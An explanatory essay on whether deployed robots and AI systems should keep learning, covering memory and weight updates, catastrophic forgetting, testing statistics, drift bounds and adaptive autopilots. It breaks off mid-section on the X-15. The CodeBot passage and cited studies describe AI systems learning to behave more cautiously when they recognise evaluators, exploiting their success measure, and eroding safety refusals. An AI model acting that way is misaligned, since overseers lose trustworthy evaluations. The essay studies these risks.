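# Safety of continual learning in deployed robots and AI systems

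## What it means for a deployed system to keep learning

Continual learning is the ability of an AI system or robot to change its behaviour in response to what it encounters in use, and to keep the change. Most systems on sale lack it. Suppose a household robot that tidies the floor before vacuuming mistakes a black cable for a shadow on day 1 and pulls a lamp off a table. If the maker shipped it with learning switched off, it will make the same mistake on day 100 in the same conditions. The same model with learning switched on may have stopped by the end of the first week. By day 100 it may also have picked up an unwanted habit, such as skipping the nursery because a child there used to shout at it. The maker will have tested neither change. The safety question is whether people should allow a robot that learns into their homes, and under what limits.

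### Training, weights and release

Both robots run on a neural network, a large web of simple, connected computing units. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. The weights start out random. In training, a computer feeds the network examples, compares its output with the output its developers want, and nudges each weight in the direction that shrinks the error. What the network can do depends on its weights, which is why *Teaching AI to learn* (2026), from the news site Transformer, treats learning and updating weights as the same thing. Developers of language models then adjust the weights further so that the model behaves acceptably and refuses harmful requests. Deployment means putting the finished network to work for users. A release is when the maker hands over a particular version.

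*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual order of development as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. It uses the example of an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. The developers freeze CodeBot's weights, test it and ship it, and users then work with the same model for months. Meanwhile, the developers may gather feedback, train a second version, and test and ship that too. If CodeBot instead learns continually, its weights change whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months, users are working with a different network from the one the evaluators tested.

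The main reason to let a deployed system keep learning is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions it was trained or tested in and those it now operates in. The cable on the dark floor is a small example. A coding assistant trained in January faces another in March, when programmers begin to use software libraries released since then. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* (2026), the researchers Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik argue that current systems perform unpredictably when conditions differ greatly from their training data, and that teams of engineers then have to rebuild them. Learning during use is one remedy, but it creates a shift of its own, because a robot that learns in one flat gets new data only from that flat.

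### Where the change sits

"Learning" covers several mechanisms, and the changes they make differ greatly in how long they last and how easy they are to undo. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems by the part that changes.

A frozen system has no part that keeps learning after deployment. If a frozen photo app labels a picture of a dog as a cat today, it will label that picture the same way tomorrow, for every user.

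Learning within one session relies on the context window, the stretch of text that a language model can take in at once. If a user tells a chatbot about a nut allergy at the start of a conversation, it will suggest recipes without nuts until the conversation ends, but a new conversation starts without that information. This is a borderline case of continual learning because nothing learned lasts beyond the session, though sessions can now be very long. Transformer puts the largest context windows at one to two million tokens (fragments of words), and two million tokens is roughly 25 novels.

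A system with a memory store saves information to files or a database and reads it back later, while its weights stay fixed. For example, a chatbot can use a memory store to greet a returning user by name a month later.

Learning at the last level changes the system's weights or the way its parts fit together. For example, a dictation program could adjust its network each time its owner corrects a word, and so gradually adapt to its owner's accent.

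Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish frozen systems from those that keep changing by looking at z(s,t), the internal state of the system after turn t of session s. The system draws its answer to an input x from a probability distribution p(· | z(s,t), x). In a frozen system, z(s,t) equals the starting state z(0,0) for every s and t, so the distribution depends on x alone and a test made at release holds for all users at all times. In the other systems, some part of z changes, whether context, store or weights, so the same question can get a different answer next month. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions from the developer and one-off retraining by a user (fine-tuning), because each takes a deliberate act.

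Notes alone can change a model's behaviour substantially, as an experiment in Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) illustrates. Anthropic gave its model Claude a folder for notes and set it to play the video game Pokémon Red. *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), from the Hungarian science site Qubit, recounts one episode. Claude had to cross a cave system from west to east, but its notes wrongly placed a building by the western entrance on the eastern side. When it left the building, it therefore acted as if it had already made the crossing. It fell from the same ledge three times and then walked back to the previous town. Anthropic next ran a procedure it calls dreaming, in which the model reviews its notes between sessions and checks them against the full log. That corrected the entry, and Claude went straight into the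 cave and reached the city beyond it in a little under 2,000 steps. This is one episode in one game, but the model's weights did not change, so the note is the likely cause of both the failure and the recovery.

The episode also shows why the level at which a system learns matters for safety. A person can read a false note and delete it, but a harmful pattern in the weights can't be dependably removed that way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay compares the repair to brain surgery and says nobody knows how to do it reliably.

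### Who approves the change

Systems also differ in who checks a change before it affects anyone. A locked system does not learn in use, so there is nothing to check between releases. With gated updates, the developer collects experience, trains on it, tests the result and releases it as a numbered version. With on-site learning, a single machine updates itself where it works, without a release step. Fleet learning pools experience from many machines and updates all of them, so a lesson from one robot's mishap with a cable can spread to ten thousand others, and so can a bad habit. A company can gate fleet updates too, but the fleet column in the table below covers only pooled changes that spread without a gate.

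Large language models have locked weights, and their makers change them by releasing new versions. *AI #195* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra among the new models of November 2026. Smaller firms sell faster gated updating. Datawizz (2026) turns the edits, complaints and reopened tickets of a company's customers into training data, and checks each update against real traffic before rollout. Trajectory, a start-up with 18 staff, retrains openly available models on feedback from its clients' applications. Inc. Russia reports that these clients include Nvidia and the legal software firm Harvey, and that the founders insist on keeping people in control of the training. Both descriptions come from the sellers, and how strict either gate is depends on the customer.

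Memory stores often don't check new memories before agents use them. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps), lets several agents write to one store, so a note from one agent can change what another does. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that traces each memory to the agent and session it came from, and a way to restore earlier versions. These features help people find and undo a bad change after it has happened.

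Products that retrain on site are harder to find. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a continual-learning feature from MVTec, a machine-vision software company, for adapting to changing production environments. The feature probably counts as on-site learning, although a factory that tests the retrained model before switching to it has added its own check before deployment.

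| Where the change sits | Locked | Gated | On-site | Fleet, without a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (frozen) | Weights of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra between releases | – | – | – |
| Session | – | – | Any chatbot conversation | – |
| Memory store | – | – | ChatGPT's recall of a user's name; Claude's notes in Pokémon Red | Claude Managed Agents sharing one store |
| Weights | – | Datawizz; Trajectory | MVTec's factory-vision feature (probably) | No general-purpose product known |

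One product can occupy several cells. A Claude agent has locked weights, but its context changes by the minute and it may share a store with other agents, so the system that people use can change even though the network is frozen.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The bottom row of the table has few entries partly because of catastrophic forgetting. When developers train a network on new data, it tends to lose earlier abilities, often suddenly and almost completely. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports that it persists in modern language models and may be worse in larger ones.

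An example with two weights shows how training on one kind of object can change how a robot handles another. Suppose the household robot pushes objects out of its way with a force of *a* newtons, and adds *b* newtons if the object is glass. The maker trains it on glass vases, for which the right push is 2 newtons. Both weights start at zero and share the correction equally, so they end at *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. In its new home, the robot meets only cardboard boxes, which need a push of 4 newtons. Because none of these objects are glass, training raises *a* to 4 and leaves *b* at 1. The robot now pushes boxes correctly, but it will push the next vase with 5 newtons, two and a half times what the vase can safely take.

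The setting *a* = 4 and *b* = −2 handles both objects. Training on boxes alone cannot reach it, because the new data contains no information about *b*.

The same example illustrates the trade-off between stability (keeping old skills) and plasticity (learning new ones). If the maker fixes *a* at 1, the vase is safe but the box gets only a quarter of the push it needs. If the maker lets *a* rise halfway, to 2.5, the push is 1.5 too weak for the box and 1.5 too strong for the vase. Real networks have billions of weights, which leaves far more room for settings that work for both old and new skills, but each weight also affects far more old behaviour.

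One of those old behaviours may be a safety rule. A language model learns to refuse dangerous requests through training that changes the same weights it uses for everything else, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay points out that nothing keeps the two separate. A model that keeps learning from its users could stop refusing such requests, just as the robot stopped handling glass gently, even if no one attacks it.

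Developers have partial remedies. They can mix old examples in with the new. Practising on vases and boxes together does lead the robot to *a* = 4, *b* = −2, but this method works only for skills that someone thought to keep practising. Developers can also leave the original weights alone and train a small set of extra ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation, which Google offers to customers for adjusting its Gemini models. According to Transformer, this suits small updates but fails for large changes of skill. Google's experimental Titans design keeps the main network frozen while a small memory module beside it updates its own weights whenever the input is surprising.

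Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in a podcast that Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) summarises. He has a stake in being right, because he co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. A cure that works in the laboratory would also still have to work at the size of a commercial language model.

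### Where products stood in late 2026

Learning within a session and learning through a memory store are ordinary features of commercial products. Memory features are still expanding. Anthropic announced dreaming for Managed Agents on 6 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents 'dream'* (2026). At that point, dreaming was a research preview and memory was in public beta, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*.

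As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that any leading developer has shipped a general model that updates its own weights as people use it. Some insiders had expected otherwise, including Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, whom Transformer quotes predicting that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" during 2026. Yet in late October, Google Research's *The sleep framework* (2026) described language models as "largely static" once deployed. On 2 December, Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) likewise reported that the reasoning models companies use do not learn continuously from what their staff know. The article profiles a firm that sells a remedy, a companion model that learns a company's habits and rewrites requests before they reach the large model, but its account of the gap agrees with Google's.

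Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* (2026) describes Google's sleep framework, which alternates between two phases. The model holds new information in short-term components while awake, then stops taking input during sleep and moves that information into new weights reserved for it. Still asleep, it then trains on examples it has generated. In the two-weight robot, this would mean giving boxes their own weight. When Google's researchers taught a model one unfamiliar language after another, it lost the earlier languages under standard retraining, but its performance stayed almost level with the sleep method. Google has not put the method into a product.

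A preprint of 16 November went further in one respect, because the model edited its own weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other universities gave an open model of 27 billion weights access to its own network and a set of graded maths problems. In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. Nobody has yet replicated the work. The researchers want a person to approve every model produced this way, which would make the process a gated update.

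The same article mentions a related result from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where GPT-6 Astra altered 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a standard maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Altering very few weights can evidently change behaviour a great deal, so counting the weights that differ is an unreliable way to judge how much a system has changed.

Outsiders would have trouble noticing if a developer turned on this kind of learning. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, companies disclose little about how often they update the models they serve. Search Engine Journal expects that a model with a sleep phase would take in new facts on a schedule outsiders couldn't see, with no release to announce.

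## The argument for locking learning before release

Makers who ship a system with learning switched off can defend the choice with four premises:

1. A test gives evidence about the version tested.
2. Learning in use produces other versions.
3. Those versions act before anyone has tested them.
4. Untested behaviour is unacceptable where errors injure people.

If all four hold, a system whose errors can injure people should not learn in use. This rules out a household robot that changes overnight and returns to work in the morning without being tested. The argument permits gated updates, because the maker tests each new version before deploying it. It does not apply to a music app, whose worst mistake wastes a few minutes of the listener's time.

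### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the maker wants to show that the robot breaks something or hurts someone in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, where a run is one complete task. If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.001, that chance is 5% when *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, or about 2,994.2. The maker therefore needs 2,995 failure-free runs to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. A robot with a higher failure rate would complete that many runs without a failure less than 5% of the time. A shorter test is much weaker evidence. For example, a robot that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure.

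Now suppose the robot does 200 tasks a day and updates its weights every night. Each version then has a record of at most 200 runs. Solving (1 − *p*)^200 = 0.05 gives *p* = 1.49%, so even a day without failures can only show that a version's failure rate is below about 1.5%, which is fifteen times the maker's target. That record is also complete only in the evening, a few hours before the robot replaces the version. To show that one version meets the target, the robot would have to stop learning for 15 days.

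The maker could speed up testing by copying each night's version onto 15 test robots, which would complete 3,000 runs in a day. That is affordable for one learning robot. But if ten thousand robots each learn in a different home, they produce ten thousand versions a night, and the maker would need 150,000 test robots to keep up.

Cars need far longer tests because fatal crashes are rare. According to *Certified Control* (2021), it would take 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers, and any change to the code invalidates the record. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set a stricter target of one death per billion hours. At 30 miles an hour, that comes to 30 billion miles, and they argued that changing one line of the planning software would restart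 the count. They worked at Mobileye and were proposing a rule-based safety model as an alternative to testing by mileage, so they had a reason to stress its difficulty, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

The simple formula can also overstate a system's reliability, because it assumes that every run has the same chance of failure and that runs are independent. If a robot picks up the same three socks from the same carpet 200 times, that is weaker evidence of reliability than 200 independent runs would be. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor who suspects that runs are correlated may need an infeasible amount of testing, or other evidence that rules out the pessimistic explanations for a record without failures.

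Targeted tests can reduce the burden of testing, but only for faults that somebody already suspects. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) gives an example from software debugging in which making a fault appear in 30% of runs instead of 1% cuts the number of clean runs needed for 99% confidence from 458 to 13. A maker who suspects that an update has made the robot worse at handling glass can therefore test it by having it move a dozen or so vases.

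Premise 1 is weakest where it implies that old evidence becomes worthless. One night's learning rarely changes everything about a robot, so its earlier record should count for something. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how much. In their example, an assessor must judge whether a driverless car with a clean winter record is safe to drive in the same city in summer. Difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The assessor also starts out 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios in each season. The method then uses the most pessimistic assumptions that fit these beliefs.

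After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that confidence to about 89.9%, roughly as much as another 120 failure-free summer scenarios would. Each of the older winter scenarios is therefore worth about an eighth of a summer one on average here, and further winter scenarios add less and less.

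The car in this example stays the same while the season changes, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. For a learning robot, the assessor's 90% confidence would be the hardest part to justify, because weather records can support a belief that summer is no worse than winter, but no comparable evidence exists for the robot's latest update. Doubt also accumulates over repeated updates. If an assessor is 90% confident that each update did no harm, and the judgements are independent, the confidence that none of 30 updates did harm is about 4%.

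### When a changed system counts as a new one

Premise 2 seems true by definition if any learned change makes a system new. But a robot that has learned where the sofa is hasn't changed in a way that matters to a safety test. If nearly all learned changes were like this, the maker could ignore nearly all the new versions.

It is hard to tell beforehand which changes will be harmless. The two-weight robot became dangerous to glass after learning about cardboard. In a real robot, a change can spread by many more routes. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, divide a robot's state into five parts: its control policy, perception, memory, planning and model of its own body. These parts depend on each other, so a robot that adds a skill to its memory may also need to change how it controls its limbs.

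*R-BED* (2026) proposes a framework for evaluating AI systems in which every intervention, even a safety improvement, is a new claim that needs its own evidence. The maker reviews existing evidence only when its period of validity ends or something it depends on changes. A robot could therefore learn where the sofa stands without triggering a new test of its grip strength, as long as the maker has correctly listed what the grip test depends on. For a neural network, that list is hard to keep short because one weight can affect many behaviours.

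The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* also separates "learned" AI, which stays under the designer's direct control, from "learning" AI, which adapts in operation, and calls for different safety methods for each. A designer can establish the safety of learned AI during design and validation, according to a passage quoted by Urban Air Mobility News. Learning AI may adapt in ways that degrade its performance and weaken its original safety profile, according to another passage in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

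A more ambitious reply to premise 2 is to test the learning process instead of the versions it produces. If a maker could show that a robot's way of learning leads only to safe versions, whatever the robot encounters, the number of versions would no longer matter. Nguyen and colleagues think that certifying a robot that keeps learning requires certifying the process. They also report that robot-safety standards assume fixed behaviour and give no clear way to recertify a machine that changes, so a maker who tested the learning process today would have no standard to meet.

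### How CodeBot's tests expire

The essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes six months of learning by an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known software flaws, and writes secure code by default, so it passes and goes into use.

Some of CodeBot's users are security researchers with legitimate reasons to discuss software flaws. CodeBot learns from these conversations and gets better at exploiting flaws, so the finding that its ability is limited goes out of date. Other users object when it refuses a request and explain that they need the code to test their own defences. Most of them are telling the truth. If CodeBot learns from whether its users are satisfied, it will learn that giving way after an objection usually turns out well, and it will refuse less often.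 CodeBot may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask and respond to them more cautiously than it does to everyone else, in which case a new evaluation would measure only its behaviour during evaluations.

In the essay's example, a government institute tests model M, but users interact with M′, then M″, and so on, as it keeps learning. If the institute reported that M could not help anyone build a biological weapon, that finding would become less reliable over time, because each interaction might change the information the model has or will give out. Continual testing isn't a simple remedy, because a system that learns from its interactions also learns from the tests, and may learn how to pass them.

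CodeBot is hypothetical, and the essay reports no measurements. Some experimental evidence supports its claim about refusals. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes tests of a coding agent on harmful requests, first without memory of past work and then with strategies drawn from its experience. The agent's safety training was less effective with the memory. However, the experiment tested a memory store, while the essay's claim is about weights.

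### Testing each update before it acts

Premise 3 depends on how the maker arranges the learning, so engineers can try to make it false. The robot could learn on its charging dock at night, test the updated version in a simulated flat, and go back to the old version if the new one fails. Nguyen and colleagues call this kind of check a verification gate. At nine seconds per simulated task, 2,995 runs would take about seven and a half hours.

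The simulator is the weak point, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show with two driving policies. Suppose engineers have checked a simulator against the real road and found that it predicts the first policy's accident rate almost perfectly. The second policy very occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. Because the first policy never did this, the engineers had no reason to model how drivers would react, and the simulator can miss the crash. A simulator that was accurate for a robot's earlier behaviour may therefore be wrong once the robot has learned more, and it is most likely to be wrong about the newly learned behaviour.

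A nightly test also needs a judge to score the results. If the judge learns too, a better score may mean only that the judge has become more lenient. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends separating the evaluators that choose which updates to keep from those that assess safety. Using a different model as the second judge may not be enough, because two models trained on the same data can share blind spots.

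Even an accurate average score can rise while the robot gets worse at some tasks. In a home full of boxes, an update that makes the robot better with boxes and worse with vases will raise its overall score. Nguyen and colleagues propose a rule that no update may reduce performance on a protected list of safety skills. They know of no humanoid robot that enforces such a rule.

Another approach leaves the learned part untested and limits what it can do. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers need not recheck the whole machine after an update if the changed part still meets its contracts, the stated guarantees that other parts rely on. A runtime monitor checks the learned controller and can switch control to a simpler one that engineers have verified. In the household robot, a fixed force limiter could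 stop the arm from pushing glass with 5 newtons, whatever the network had learned. This approach protects people only from hazards that a monitor can detect in time. It is easy to check a force limit, but much harder to check whether the robot has left toys where someone might trip.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) requires the safety argument for an automated vehicle to remain valid at all times after deployment. A robot that learns on Monday night and is tested on Friday would not meet that standard in between, unless its maker could show that nothing important had changed.

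### Limiting how far each update can move the system

A drift bound limits how far a learning system may move from the version that passed its tests. It measures this change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two versions give to the same event. If one version drops a cup in 2% of runs and another does so in 5%, the distance between them is at least 3 percentage points.

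Let P₀ be the distribution of outcomes for the tested version on one run, and Pᵢ the distribution after *i* updates. Let F be the event that a run ends in failure, with P₀(F) at most *p*. If each update moves the distribution by at most *e* in total variation, then no event can become more likely by more than *e* in one step, and this includes failure:

Pᵢ(F) ≤ Pᵢ₋₁(F) + *e*

Adding up *k* steps gives:

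Pₖ(F) ≤ *p* + *ke*

With *p* = 0.1%, *e* = 0.01% and *k* = 30, the failure rate after a month of nightly updates is at most 0.1% + 30 × 0.01% = 0.4%. For a robot that does 200 tasks a day, the worst case rises from one failure to four every five days. The robot reaches this limit only if every update pushes in the same harmful direction. But the limit grows with each update, reaching 3.75% after a year, so the maker has to test again at intervals. To stay at or below 0.2%, the maker can allow up to ten updates between full tests.

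This weakens premise 3 considerably, because the maker can now make claims about versions that nobody has tested. But those claims depend on knowing *e*, which is hard to establish for a neural network.

The number of changed weights doesn't show how much a model's behavior has changed. In the Massachusetts Institute of Technology experiment, GPT-6 Astra's tiny edit to a small model changed the probability of a right answer by 40.2 percentage points. The total variation distance on that test was therefore at least 40.2%, about four thousand times the allowance in the example.

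Measuring *e* by experiment takes longer than the testing it is meant to replace. The maker could run the old and new versions on the same tasks and compare the outcomes. To show with 95% confidence that they differ in fewer than 1 task in 10,000, it would need 29,956 pairs of runs with no differences. At 200 tasks a day, checking one night's learning this way would take 150 days, while a full test of the new version to 1 in 1,000 takes 15.

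A useful update would probably fail this check. If a cable lies in the robot's way on 1 task in 200, learning to avoid it changes the outcome of 0.5% of tasks, which is fifty times the allowance. The maker could limit only the increase in failures and let improvements through, but it would then need to know the new version's failure rate, which it didn't know to begin with.

The bound also holds only for the mix of tasks on which the maker measured *e*. In a home without glass, the two-weight robot's new way of pushing vases changes no outcomes, so a check on daily tasks would find nothing wrong until someone brought home a glass vase. Updates can also vary in size, so a month of tiny changes is poor evidence that the next one will be tiny. *Your Agent May Misevolve* reports that an agent in a service scenario could suddenly begin to exploit its measure of success after specific incidents.

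A maker could try to guarantee *e* by design, for example by letting the learned part act only in situations that make up less than 1 task in 10,000. That would keep the bound, but it would leave the robot very little to learn. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay lists drift bounds among possible responses to continual learning and says that none of these responses is fully developed.

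### How much untested behaviour people accept

Applied strictly, premise 4 would ground every new aircraft, because no test programme can cover everything an aircraft type will do over its lifetime. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that flight tests before certification might amount to about 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series had already made more than 62 million. The paper proposes that regulators need enough confidence only for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If no failures occur in that period, that record supports flying a larger fleet for the next six months.

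So people accept behaviour that testing has not fully covered, as long as exposure grows in step with the evidence. This approach is less useful for a learning robot. The aircraft's early record counts because its design is the same in the seventh month as in the first. A maker could let twenty robots learn in volunteers' homes before letting ten thousand do so, but that trial would provide evidence about the learning method and very little about the particular versions that the ten thousand would produce.

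The acceptable amount of untested behaviour also depends on how badly a failure could hurt someone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies this principle to machine learning in general. Under its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, EASA will at first keep models trained on labelled examples out of the most safety-critical functions. It is stricter with models trained on unlabelled data, because the methods for checking them are less mature. By the same reasoning, a home robot could learn which room to clean first while its grip force stayed locked. Premise 4 then supports locking the dangerous functions, and the maker has to show that they are separate from the functions that keep learning.

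The most serious objection is that locking can also harm people. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends weighing the risk of an update against the risk of not updating, which may be greater if someone has found a critical flaw or the operating environment has changed. Distribution shift can also put a locked robot in conditions that no test covered. Premise 4 leaves out the harm that an untested change might prevent.

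This objection is weaker when the maker can quickly fix the problem for every robot. If thousands of robots trip over the same kind of cable and the maker can release a tested fix within a week, the update removes most of the harm without letting any robot learn on its own. The case for on-site learning is stronger when a release takes many months, or when the hazard exists in only one home and no general release will ever address it. Some regulators already allow a middle option by approving planned changes in advance, although *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes it as unresolved whether gradual drift could qualify under the EU's AI Act.

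### The makers' other reasons

Makers would have reason to lock their products even if testing were cheap, because identical machines are much easier to learn about. Ten thousand locked robots that each do 200 tasks a day together complete 2,995 tasks in about two minutes, and every task is evidence about the same version. If the robots learn separately, a good record in one home is much weaker evidence of how a robot in another home will perform.

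Faults are also easier to reproduce in a locked robot. If a customer reports that it dropped a kettle, an engineer can load the same version, replay the sensor recording and usually see the same mistake. With a learning robot, the engineer needs the weights from the time of the accident, and the robot may have overwritten them that night.

Recalls depend on the same uniformity. *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019) describes a safety defect as one that may put a group of vehicles of similar design at risk, and the maker then notifies their owners. If each car had learned to brake differently, the maker would struggle to identify which owners to notify. Rollback is simple for a locked product, because the maker reinstalls the previous version. A learning robot restored to its factory state loses everything useful it has learned about the household, and it may learn the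 same bad behavior again because it returns to the same home.

When a locked machine injures someone, investigators working out who is responsible can concentrate on its design, its maintenance and how people used it. The FAA considers the designer and maintainer of an AI system accountable for it, unless the law assigns that responsibility to someone else. Learning in use adds another possible cause, which may arise in the owner's home, outside the maker's control. Nguyen and colleagues find that responsibility for harm from such learned behaviour is still unclear, and that there is no agreed way to audit a learned change afterwards. Makers therefore have a commercial as well as a safety interest in locking, since it reduces disputes about who was at fault for an accident.

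Privacy is only a limited reason to lock learning before release. A robot that learns in a home has to keep something of what its cameras and microphones pick up, and the owner cannot easily check what its weights retain. But if a maker locks its robots and collects recordings to train the next version, more data leaves the home than if the robot learned on site and sent nothing back.

Locking also gives attackers fewer ways to change a robot's behavior. With a learning robot, an attacker may only need to control what it experiences, for instance by rewarding it whenever it opens the front door to a stranger. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes how the same weakness can arise without an attacker, when stored experience contains unsafe patterns that override a system's original constraints. Experience can't make lasting changes to a locked robot, but its maker still has to protect the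 channel that delivers new versions, because a forged release could reach every robot at once.

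## Stability: aircraft controllers that adapt in flight

A system that learns in use can become dangerous even if nobody tampers with it, its sensors are accurate and its goal is correct. What it learns changes how it acts, its actions change what its sensors measure next, and it learns from those measurements. Aircraft engineers have worked with such feedback loops since the 1950s, when they began to design autopilots that adjust their own settings in flight. Such an autopilot may have only a few adjustable numbers, so engineers can work out its failures by hand.

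### A gain that never stops rising

Suppose the household robot has to carry a tray along a straight line. Let *x* be its distance from the line in centimetres, *u* the sideways speed at which it steers, and *d* the speed at which a sloping floor makes it drift. If *x*′ is the rate at which *x* changes per second, then:

*x*′ = *u* + *d*

The robot steers back towards the line at a speed proportional to its error, so *u* = −*kx*. Engineers call *k* the gain, and a higher gain means a harder correction. The maker doesn't know which gain will suit each home, so the robot learns it by raising *k* whenever it is off the line:

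*k*′ = *x*²

On a level floor, *d* is zero and the rule works. The sum *x*² + *k*² stays constant because its rate of change, 2*x*(−*kx*) + 2*k*(*x*²), is zero. If the robot starts 3 cm from the line with a gain of 0, it returns to the line and its gain settles at 3.

Now suppose the floor slopes and *d* = 1. The robot can no longer reach the line, because it needs some error to keep steering against the drift. It soon settles near the point where *kx* = 1, which makes its error about 1/*k*. The learning rule then becomes *k*′ = 1/*k*², and the solution is roughly:

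*k* = (3*t*)^(1/3)

The gain grows more and more slowly but never stops growing. At first this seems to help. After one minute, the gain is about 5.6 and the robot is 1.8 mm from the line. After ten minutes, the gain is about 12.2 and the distance is down to 0.8 mm.

The trouble comes from delay, because real motors take time to follow a command. Suppose each command passes through two lags of 0.1 seconds, where a lag closes about 63% of the remaining gap every tenth of a second. The robot's motion then depends on the solutions of this equation:

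0.01*s*³ + 0.2*s*² + *s* + *k* = 0

A swing dies out only if 0.2 × 1 is greater than 0.01 × *k*, so the gain has to stay below 20. Above that, each correction comes so late that it makes the next swing bigger. The gain reaches 20 when *t* = 20³ ÷ 3, or about 2,667 seconds (44 minutes). Until then the robot has appeared to behave well, and its error is now half a millimetre, the smallest so far. From then on, any bump can start the robot swaying about 1.6 times a second, and the swaying grows. The larger swings increase *x*², so the gain rises even faster, and the rule cannot lower it.

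A 40-minute test of this robot would have shown steady improvement and no faults. Counting failure-free runs would not have revealed the danger either, because it begins only when the gain passes 20.

### Repairs and what they cost

Control engineers have three standard fixes for this problem. One is a dead zone, which stops the learning while the error is small. If the robot ignores errors below 1 mm, its gain stops at 10, well under the limit, but it stays 1 mm off the line for as long as the slope lasts. The maker also has to know how steep the floors will be. On a slope that causes three times as much drift, the gain would have to reach 30 before the error fell below 1 mm, and it would pass 20 after about five minutes.

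Leakage makes the gain decay slowly, changing the rule to *k*′ = *x*² − *σk*. With *σ* = 0.001, decay balances learning at a gain of 10 on the original slope. But the robot now forgets what it has not recently needed. After an hour on a level floor, its gain falls from 10 to about 0.3. The next slope will push it nearly 1 cm off the line before it relearns, about ten times as far as it would with a gain of 10.

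The maker can also put a ceiling on the gain, for example at 15. This keeps the robot stable on any slope, but the maker has to know how the motors behave to set it. If wear increases each lag to 0.15 seconds, the robot becomes unstable at a gain of 13.3, which is below the ceiling. If new wheels double the effect of every command, the safe limit falls from 20 to 10. A lower ceiling allows for more of these changes, but the robot then stays further off the line on steep floors.

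When the maker knows these facts, adaptive control offers a proof about the learning rule that covers every setting the rule can reach. Makers of large neural networks lack such a proof, which is the kind of evidence that would answer premise 2 of the argument for locking. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, describes such a rule for an aircraft. The rule pulls the learned settings back once their combined size passes a fixed limit, and it guarantees stability if the aircraft fits the assumptions of the proof, including that the designers know how far the control surfaces can move. Dydek and colleagues developed the controller to find out how modern theory would have dealt with a fatal accident in 1967.

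### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968, reaching heights of more than 350,000 feet. Its control surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air at the top of a flight and a strong effect lower down, so no single gain suited the whole flight. Two of the three aircraft had conventional systems whose gains the pilot could select. The third, the X-15-3, had Honeywell's MH-96, an adaptive autopilot that set its own gains.

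According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation small. Unlike the robot's rule, the MH-96 could lower the gain as well as raise it.

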